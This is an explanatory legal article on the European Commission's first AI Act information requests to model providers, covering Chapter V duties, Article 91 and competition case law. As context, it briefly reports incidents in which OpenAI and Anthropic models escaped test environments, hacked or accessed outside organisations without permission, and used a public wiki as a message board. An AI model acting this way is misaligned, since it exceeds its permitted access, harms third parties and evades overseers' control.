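# Legal basis and procedure of the European Commission's first AI Act information requests

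## The August 2026 requests and the rules they enforce

In late August 2026 the European Commission used its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act for the first time. Its AI Office, which supervises the makers of large AI models, sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some of the questions were about safety and security, such as how developers of the most advanced models guard them against theft. Others were about copyright and the material companies use to train their models. The Commission did not name the companies.

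The letters were requests for information, a preliminary step after which the Commission may or may not start a formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Until August 2026, the Commission could not compel these companies to answer. In July, the month before this changed, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests.

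### Models, providers and their duties

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission made the August requests to enforce Chapter V, which covers the models inside those products.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are the standard example. The same model can answer questions in a chat window, write software, or drive an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market,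 and lawyers disagree about what that exception means for a model that causes harm during testing.

The provider of a model is the company or person that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A company based outside the EU, such as in California or Hangzhou, takes on the duties of a provider once it offers its model in the EU. Under Article 54, it must first appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk.

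Article 53 contains the duties that apply to providers of general-purpose models at large. There are four of them:

- The provider draws up technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It keeps this file current and gives it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It supplies information to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do.
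- It puts in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model, the training-data summary.

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training-data summary, so the copyright half of the August requests could apply to a wider range of companies than the safety half.

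EU copyright law contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights. In a reply that the European Parliament (2026) published, the Commission explained that a provider's copyright policy must enable it to identify and comply with these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The policy is not a general ban on training on protected works. The Commission described the AI Act's duties as supporting compliance with copyright law. A case on how far the exception extends is pending before the Court of Justice of the EU (C-250/25). Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a policy and has published a summary, but does not check the training data work by work for infringements. The August letters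 are therefore unlikely to establish whether a company copied a particular publisher's books.

The Commission issued a template for the training-data summary in July 2025. It has sections for general information about the model, the sources of the data and how the provider processed them. For data scraped from the internet, a provider lists the top 10 per cent of domains by volume of content taken, with a lower figure for small companies. The summary describes the training material in broad categories, with much less detail than an inventory. Because the summary must be public, the AI Office can check without requesting information whether a company has published one.

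Article 55 adds duties for a smaller group, providers of models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has a comparable impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among its examples cyberattacks, disasters with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and AI that escapes human control, manipulates people harmfully or endangers their fundamental rights.

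Providers must notify the Commission of these models and evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that the models may pose in the EU. They must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. They must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

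These terms are broad, and the Act relies on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to spell out what they require. The Code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show compliance, while others must do so another way. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's public help desk for the Act.

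### Why the Commission enforces these duties, and why only since August 2026

EU countries usually enforce EU product law themselves, through national market surveillance authorities, and much of the AI Act follows that pattern. General-purpose models are an exception. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V and has it entrust the work to the AI Office. The reason given in the recitals is that the EU can gather expertise in one place. There is also a practical reason. A provider usually offers the same model in all 27 member states, so national enforcement would duplicate work that few authorities could afford the staff to do. National authorities can still ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it.

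Several authorities share supervision of finished AI systems. According to the Commission's press release, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the rest, except for systems used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. For the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 and 55, the Commission is the only supervisor.

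The AI Office was still growing when the work began. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported earlier in 2026 that the Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became its lead scientific adviser. The Office also opened channels for employees of AI companies, downstream providers and members of the public to report suspected breaches.

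The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 113, Chapter V, which contains the duties, applied from the earlier date, while the powers to request information, evaluate models and order corrective measures are in Chapter IX, which applied a year later with most of the Act. The article on fines for providers of general-purpose models was also delayed until 2026, although most of its chapter applied from 2025. Shortly before the powers began, Soares (2026) pointed out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that for a year the Commission could not investigate a breach of these duties, order a remedy or impose a fine.

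Under Article 111, a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. Until then, a missing training-data summary is a breach only if the model was placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, did not change the start of enforcement against model providers. It postponed other parts of the Act, notably the rules on high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

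During the intervening year, the Commission received notifications and information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, working-level talks about how providers assess and reduce risk. Its help desk describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after 2 August, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, describes supervision in that first year as very cooperative.

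In the spring, the two companies that later attracted the most attention were cooperating voluntarily to different degrees. On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI had offered access to its new model on its own initiative. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed access to its models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the AI Office had its full powers in August.

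By the end of July, the Commission almost had the legal powers it could use, and there was a set of incidents to which it might apply them. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists powers ranging from requests for documents, through access to models and corrective measures, to fines. The Commission started with the mildest of these.

### How the requests became public

Mätzler dates the first requests to Monday 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Because his firm acts for providers, he is the closest to a first-hand source on this. He is also the only source so far to give the exact date.

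The requests became public two days later, on Wednesday 26 August, when Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the Commission had that week used its new powers for the first time. The interview appeared in French as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same day, a Commission spokesman confirmed to the regulatory news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Wider coverage followed on Tuesday 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests in Brussels and Regnier told journalists that they mostly concerned safety and respect for copyright.

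Two outlets had reported the requests by 26 August, so the date many websites give, Saturday 29 August, is wrong. The mistake probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which AFP dates to the weekend of 29–30 August.

### What the Commission asked, and whom

According to Regnier, the requests fell into two groups, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays this description from Agence Europe. Virkkunen had given more detail in the Euractiv interview.

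In the safety strand, the Commission asked whether laboratories have good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Virkkunen said the main aim was to stop anyone, including an AI, from stealing a model. A stolen model is essentially a set of files containing the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recover them. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

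In the copyright strand, the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was already questioning in January whether the leading developers met their transparency duties, because their disclosures remained vague. Euractiv found that by August many developers had provided only cursory information about their training data and some had provided none.

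Set beside the text of the Act, Virkkunen's description of the questions matches particular duties quite closely:

| Subject of the questions | Corresponding duty |
|---|---|
| Protection of models against theft, digital and physical | Article 55: adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure |
| Access for outside evaluators | Article 55: model evaluation; the recitals mention independent external testing |
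| Response to outside safety recommendations | Article 55: assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |
| Monitoring of use after release | Article 55: assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; the recitals mention monitoring after a model reaches the market |
| Compliance with copyright rules | Article 53: copyright policy |
| Missing training-data summaries | Article 53: public summary of training content |

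Article 55 does not explicitly require a developer to let outsiders test its model, and it contains no separate duty to monitor customers, so these two safety subjects have less support in the articles than the others. Both ideas come from the recitals, which suggest them as ways to meet the general duties, and from the Code of Practice, which develops them. A provider that has signed the Code would find the questions familiar. A provider that has not signed could argue that it meets Article 55 by other methods, but it would then have to explain those methods, and a request for information is well suited to obtaining that explanation.

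In August, Virkkunen did not mention any questions about companies' duty to report serious incidents or about the July break-ins, though this may only reflect what she chose to tell an interviewer. Her account makes the safety part of the August requests look like a general inspection of security practice, perhaps prompted by the break-ins but not directed at them.

It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv gave the figure of "more than 30" for the copyright requests and described the safety questions as going to leading developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises the interview, also treats the copyright letters as a separate set. AFP and MLex gave the same figure for the requests as a whole. Mätzler's account could reconcile the two versions. He writes that providers of models with systemic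 risk received additional questions on Article 55. If so, more than 30 companies probably received one main questionnaire, with an extra part for the few whose models are powerful enough, and the total need not be much higher than 30.

The Commission did not write to every provider. Virkkunen explained in August that it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. In the copyright strand, it contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal inquiries about copyright. According to Agence Europe, as reported by Cornelißen, the requests overall went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal exchange with the AI Office. This is consistent with the help desk's statement about dialogue as the first tool. If the list of recipients ever becomes public, a company's absence from it would not show that the company complies,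 because the AI Office might already have been asking it the same questions in meetings.

Mätzler reads the letters as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. His firm sells services to companies that still have to do these tasks, so he has some interest in the point. But each task had been a legal obligation, or part of meeting one, for a year, so it would be odd if the AI Office expected less.

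The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models and wrote on LinkedIn that the companies were located across the world. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article based on Commission statements and the Italian news agency ANSA, reports that in early September the Commission acknowledged recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic over the cybersecurity risks of their models but did not disclose whether either had received a formal request.

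The two facts the Commission disclosed support different conclusions about whether OpenAI and Anthropic received letters. If the letters went mainly to companies outside the informal dialogue, both were unlikely recipients, given the meetings that Reuters had described in May. But few companies develop models that anyone would count among the most advanced, and any list of them would include these two.

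### The October statements on OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, but its account of the requests did not change. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed to Reuters that the company had filed an incident report about it. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for such providers to get their advanced models under control, and added that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict or recall a model. But he also said the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cornelißen noted on 13 September that the Commission had still not disclosed whether the two companies had received formal requests. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also in contact with them, and by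 10 September it was testing recent models from both with their permission.

On 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. dpa-AFX published the report as *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and regional newspapers also ran it, including the Rhein-Zeitung (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Inside IT published a Swiss version, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), on 12 October. These were the first press reports to name companies that the Commission had sent such questions.

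Euronews published the more detailed version, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), on 14 October. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents with AI agents, summarises its main points in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen had told the International AI Summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules and had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews connected the requests to two incidents of the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which programmers share AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. According to Euronews, the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had voluntarily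 handed over insufficient.

It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether these were new requests or the ones from August. The three topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August safety strand almost word for word. Her remark that the AI Office "has started enforcing" the rules would also fit the first letters, and the words Bot Mutiny quotes from her speech do not mention any company. It is quite possible that she was describing the August requests and that OpenAI and Anthropic had been among the recipients from the beginning.

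The main evidence for a later set of letters is how the Commission chose its recipients in August. It largely left aside companies in close dialogue with the AI Office, and on 11 September it was still describing its relations with OpenAI and Anthropic in those terms. Euronews also linked the requests to specific incidents, whereas in August Virkkunen described them as covering general security practice. The point about insufficient documents also sounds like an escalation, but it would fit either date, because both companies had disclosed their incidents in July and the AI Office had several weeks to read what they had supplied before it sent requests on 24 August.

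It is unclear from the published evidence whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October were new or had been sent in August. A date on one of the letters would settle this, but neither the Commission nor the companies have provided one. If the letters were new, the AI Office moved within weeks from a broad survey of providers to questions about particular events at particular companies. If they were the August letters, October brought only their disclosure, and both companies had by then been dealing with the questions for more than a month.

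Under the Act's procedure, a request for information comes before formal proceedings, and none of the October reports described the opening of such proceedings. Euronews nevertheless wrote that the EU was investigating the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, repeated the description and added that lawyers contest whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. The description is accurate in the ordinary sense, since a regulator that sends questions about an incident is investigating it, but it goes further than the reported facts if it means formal proceedings. On 5 December Seyfferth (2026), in *Laut Bloomberg*, cited Bloomberg as reporting that the EU was preparing proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic.

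## What Article 91 lets the Commission ask for

The Commission based its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on Article 91 of the AI Act, whether it sent them in August or later. The article has five short paragraphs. The Commission's help desk for the Act publishes *Article 91* in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which marks no part of it as changed by the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can ask for a wide range of information and has few formalities to observe. The main limits come from two words, "necessary" and "purpose", which the EU courts have interpreted for decades in competition cases.

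### Existing documents and additional information

Paragraph 1 covers two kinds of material. The first is the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, including the technical file and, for a model with systemic risk, records of adversarial tests and serious incidents. The AI Office can already ask for the technical file under Article 53, so for that file Article 91 mainly adds a procedure with a stated purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines.

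The other kind is "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This includes material that the Act does not require a provider to keep, such as internal emails, contracts with data suppliers, or the minutes of a meeting where managers approved a release. On the natural reading, it also includes answers written specifically for the request. Because the paragraph refers to compliance with the whole Act, the Commission can also ask about the provider's other duties, such as whether it has appointed an EU representative.

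The word "necessary" in paragraph 1 qualifies only the additional information, so the Commission does not seem to need a special justification for requesting a document that the Act already requires the provider to keep. The general EU principle of proportionality still applies, but a provider would struggle to argue that sending its own compliance file is too burdensome.

A provider that has no technical documentation to send has probably breached Article 53, unless it is exempt. If it only lacks a ready answer to a new question, it may have done nothing wrong, but it has to find the answer.

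### Talks beforehand, and requests from the scientific panel

Under paragraph 2, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. This step is optional, so a provider has no ground for complaint if it receives a request without prior talks. The article does not specify how the talks run, how long they last or who keeps a record. In practice, they help the AI Office learn what documents exist and what the company calls them, so that it can write a shorter request that is easier to answer. It is unclear whether the technical compliance dialogues of the Act's first year count as structured dialogues under paragraph 2, but this does not affect the validity of a request.

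Paragraph 3 sets out a separate route that starts with the scientific panel. The panel's experts serve two-year terms, as the European Commission announced on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their work includes alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising it on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel cannot write to a provider itself, so it sends the Commission a "duly substantiated" request, meaning one with reasons and supporting material, and the Commission decides whether to issue a request for information.

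On this route, access to the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks, whereas under paragraph 1 the information has to help the Commission assess compliance. The panel might want to know, for instance, whether a new model can help an untrained person carry out a cyberattack, even though nobody suspects its provider of a breach. Because this route expressly requires proportionality, the Commission should weigh the burden on the provider against the information's value to the panel.

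Paragraph 3 refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but in the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 68(2) sets the conditions for membership and Article 68(3) sets out the tasks. A court would almost certainly treat the reference as a mistake and read it as Article 68(3). Commission officials did not mention the panel in their public remarks on the August letters, and the questions about copyright would have been an odd subject for it.

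### What every request must state

Paragraph 4 contains five items that the Commission must put in any request, whichever route it takes.

The legal basis identifies the power the Commission is using, so that the provider can distinguish a formal request from the informal inquiries the AI Office also makes. The purpose lets the provider, and later a court, check whether the Commission needs the information it requests.

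The request must also specify the information required. A provider risks a fine for an incomplete answer, and it cannot judge whether its answer is complete unless it knows exactly what the Commission wants. The time limit gives the provider a definite period to search its files, counted under rules the Commission has set out separately.

Finally, paragraph 4 requires the Commission to warn of the fines in Article 101 for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The warning serves to make sure that someone senior checks the answer before the provider sends it. Paragraph 4 does not require a warning about fines for not replying, which is relevant to whether a provider has to answer at all.

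When the Commission demands information by decision in a competition case, it must also tell the company that it can go to court, which Article 91 does not require. When it requests access to a model under Article 92, it must state "the purpose and reasons" of the request, whereas Article 91 mentions only the purpose. A valid Article 91 request could therefore explain only briefly why the Commission wants the information.

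### Who may answer

Under paragraph 5, the provider or its EU representative supplies the information. If the provider is a company, the people authorised to represent it by law or under its statutes, typically its directors, answer on its behalf. Authorised lawyers may also answer for their clients.

The clients remain fully responsible if their lawyers' answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The paragraph has no matching sentence for the EU representative, but the result should be the same, because the fines the Commission can impose under Article 101 fall on providers. If a company's engineers work in California, its lawyers draft the reply in Brussels, and the reply describes the security system incorrectly, the provider is responsible no matter which of them made the mistake.

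### What competition cases say about "purpose" and "necessary"

Article 91 is too new to have its own case law, so the best available guide is the EU courts' judgments on information requests under Regulation 1/2003, which governs the EU's competition investigations. That regulation allows the Commission to ask companies for "all necessary information". If the Commission does so by binding decision, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the time limit and the penalties. A company can challenge the decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

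The leading case began when the Commission inspected the premises of cement companies, including HeidelbergCement, in 2008 and 2009. It then sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information and, in December 2010, opened proceedings against it and seven other companies. In March 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to complete a 94-page questionnaire covering a large number of transactions in twelve member states over ten years. The Commission explained why it needed this information in little more than two short recitals, which mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and other anti-competitive practices in the markets for cement and related products.

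The General Court criticised these reasons but found them just clear enough. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and annulled the decision. It reasoned that a court can judge whether information is necessary only against the purpose the Commission has stated. If that purpose is vague, the company cannot check whether it has to hand over the information, and the court cannot review the request. The Commission must clearly indicate the suspicions it means to investigate, but it does not have to reveal everything it knows or give a precise legal analysis.

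Timing counted heavily against the Commission because more than two years had passed since the first inspections, and by then it had enough material to describe its suspicions better. The Court accepted that the Commission can be less exact early in an investigation, when it knows little.

The judgment is narrow because the Court, having found the Commission's reasons inadequate, did not rule on the company's other complaints. These included that the request was disproportionate and that a company has no duty to prepare and process information for the Commission. A note by the law firm Clifford Chance, *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016), pointed out that the Court did not directly fault the Commission for the burden of the questionnaire. HeidelbergCement won five years after the decision. By then the Commission had dropped the investigation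 because the evidence was inconclusive, so the dispute no longer had much practical importance.

Meta's case was about how broad a request can be. In May 2020, while investigating how Facebook used data, the Commission ordered the company to produce all documents from a given period that three of its executives had written or received and that contained certain search terms. It threatened a penalty of up to €8 million a day. Some of the terms were everyday phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Meta compared the investigation to a fishing expedition.

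In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court of the European Union dismissed Meta's challenge to an information request. The Commission had listed the practices it suspected, such as using an app called Onavo to collect valuable data on competing services. The court found the list clear enough and read it as exhaustive, which limited the scope of the investigation. It held that the Commission did not have to give separate reasons for each search term. The request met the necessity requirement if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it made the request, that the material might help it determine whether an infringement had taken place.

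The court also examined only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed the rest to be valid, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Competition* (2023). A general complaint about the length of a questionnaire will therefore probably fail, so a company would need to object to particular questions and explain what is wrong with each.

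In October 2020, however, the General Court's president suspended the order for Meta documents that were unrelated to the company's business and contained sensitive personal data, until the Commission set up a special procedure for them. Under this procedure, a small number of investigators examine such documents in a virtual data room, with Meta's lawyers present, before any go into the case file.

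Meta appealed against this judgment and a parallel one about Facebook Marketplace. In the Marketplace appeal, Meta challenges the refusal to assess necessity as a whole, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). On 26 February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos proposed that the Court of Justice dismiss both appeals. In his view, necessity does not depend on purely quantitative criteria, and the Commission could reasonably expect the search terms to find useful documents even though they also caught many irrelevant ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) notes that his opinion does not bind the judges. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the lenient approach to breadth is not quite settled.

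### How far these cases carry over to the AI Act

The competition case law on the basic link between purpose and necessity should carry over almost entirely. Article 91 uses nearly the same words as the competition rules, and the reasons behind the case law apply to AI providers too. They can also be fined for an incomplete answer, so they need to know the extent of their duty to cooperate.

The judgments fit Article 91 less well where they refer to suspicions. In competition law, the Commission requests information to investigate a presumed infringement, so it must identify one. Under Article 91 it requests information to assess compliance, which a supervisor can do without suspecting anyone. It would probably be enough for a letter to name the duty, such as cybersecurity under Article 55, and the aspect of it that the AI Office is checking. A stricter rule would make it very hard to survey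 many companies at once, as the Commission did in August. But a letter that stated its purpose only as "assessing compliance with the AI Act" would be open to legal challenge, because that phrase merely repeats Article 91 and is so broad that almost any question about a model could be necessary for it.

The August requests were the first the Commission sent under its new powers, so a court would probably accept a fairly general statement of purpose at that stage. It would expect more precision in a second request to the same company, or in one about an incident the company had already reported. If the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October were new requests, they were closer to follow-up requests, since both companies had already handed over documents.

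HeidelbergCement and Meta challenged binding decisions, whereas the August letters were reportedly only "simple requests". A provider may not be able to ask a court to annul such a letter, in which case it would probably have to raise vagueness or lack of necessity later, as a defence against a fine.

### Three invented questions

The easiest case is a request from the AI Office for the existing technical documentation of a model with systemic risk. The provider must keep this documentation up to date so that it can supply it on request, and the Commission need not show that the documentation is necessary. The letter must still contain the five items in paragraph 4, but a provider would gain little by disputing them.

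Suppose the AI Office asks for a new written account of how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) against theft by outsiders, employees and the model itself. This closely resembles what Virkkunen said the Commission asked in August. The account counts as additional information, and the request easily passes the necessity test because Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity and the answer would help the AI Office judge whether the company has it.

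The provider might object that it has no such document and no duty to write one. HeidelbergCement made a similar argument, and the Court of Justice left it undecided. The argument looks weak under the AI Act, because paragraph 1 mentions additional information alongside the documentation the provider has already drawn up, which suggests that the Commission may ask for more than existing papers. A company whose model carries no systemic risk would have a stronger objection if it argued that the information is unnecessary. Article 55 does not apply to that company, so a detailed account of its security would not help to assess its compliance. The Commission would need to tie the question to some other duty.

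Finally, Article 91 may not let the AI Office ask the company for a model's weights. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and Article 91 contains no exception for them, but the Act deals with access to models separately, in Article 92. Under that article, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before evaluating a model. It may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, though it may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. Obtaining the weights through an information request would let the Commission avoid these conditions, and courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that leaves part of it without effect.

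The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026, supports this reading. It lists weights alongside source code and the computers that host the model as things to which the Commission may request access under Article 92. The Commission does so by a decision that specifies the technical means and conditions, and the access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. Access need not mean a copy. A provider could offer to let the evaluators examine the weights on its own servers, and it would have a good argument for doing so, since a second copy in Brussels could also be stolen.

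Some requests are harder to classify. If the provider has already tested whether its model can break out of a closed environment, the AI Office can ask for the results under Article 91. If it has never run the test, it is less clear that Article 91 lets the AI Office demand one, because the provider would have to operate the model to produce evidence that does not yet exist, and Article 92 offers the AI Office a way to run the test itself. Similarly, a few lines of source code that show how a safety filter works could reasonably accompany a written answer, but a request for the whole codebase looks much more like a demand for access.

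## Which providers, models and events a request can cover

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information only from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". It cannot send a request to a company that only uses a model or rents out the computers the model runs on. In competition cases, the Commission can also write to competitors, customers and suppliers. An Article 91 request requires a general-purpose model, a company that counts as its provider, and a link to the EU market.

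Most of the detail on these points comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published a year before the enforcement powers began. The Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so they are the best guide to who will receive requests and what the requests will cover. However, they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

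Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less compute can still qualify. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A provider whose model passes this higher threshold can argue that it carries no systemic risk, but has to supply the evidence. Until the Commission accepts the argument, the provider's duties under Article 55 continue and the Commission can legitimately ask about safety and security.

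Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice should expect more requests than signatories, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. In July, Soares listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

### Older models and earlier events

The amended Article 111(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps the August 2027 deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025. It requires their providers to take "the necessary steps in order to comply" by then, which implies that the work should be under way and that providers are not completely exempt in the meantime. The article also contains no exception from Article 91.

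The Commission can therefore already ask when the provider first offered the model in the EU, how much computing power its training took, and what the provider has done to prepare. It would be harder for the Commission to demand a complete technical file, because the provider is not yet required to have one. If the file does not exist, the provider can say so without admitting a breach.

It can be hard to tell when an older model has become a new one. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities, and includes any changes the provider makes afterwards. A company that released a model in early 2025 and has fine-tuned it several times since therefore has until August 2027 to comply, even if it sells the latest version under a new name. A model from a new pre-training run has no such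 grace period. The Commission could usefully ask in a request which run a product came from, since outsiders often cannot tell.

Even after the deadline, the Commission does not expect providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or where information about the training data no longer exists. Providers must disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training-data summary. Those explanations would be a natural subject for requests in 2027.

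Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Article 91 does not limit how far back the Commission's questions may go, and EU courts generally apply new procedural rules immediately, including to earlier events. The Commission can therefore ask about the July break-ins, even though its powers began in August.

A fine for something that happened that year is less certain. The guidelines announce enforcement with fines against providers that are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, so a provider could argue that a breach already over by then should go unpunished. A provider that still had not filed a required report by that date would have a weaker argument. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required about an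 incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

### Providers outside the EU

Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Article 54 deals with the difficulty of supervising a company on another continent. The company's EU representative holds a written mandate, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and gives the AI Office information on a reasoned request. The AI Office may write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This notice could itself prompt a request.

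A company that offers its model in the EU is a provider under the Act even if it has not appointed a representative there. A representative makes the company easier to reach, but the Commission can also write directly to its head office, for example in California. If the company was required to appoint a representative and did not, it has also breached Article 54.

Some companies reach the EU only through their customers. Suppose an American laboratory supplies its model to an American app maker, which sells the app in Europe. The European Commission treats the laboratory as the model's provider unless the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the app maker becomes the provider and receives the information request. The app maker may know very little about how the laboratory trained the model, so its answers may not help the Commission much.

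### Open-source models

Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's reason is that publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

Many models that companies call "open" do not qualify as open-source under the European Commission's guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It may not charge for the model, and collecting personal data in return for access usually counts as charging. It may still sell optional support, ask to be credited, and include proportionate safety restrictions in the licence.

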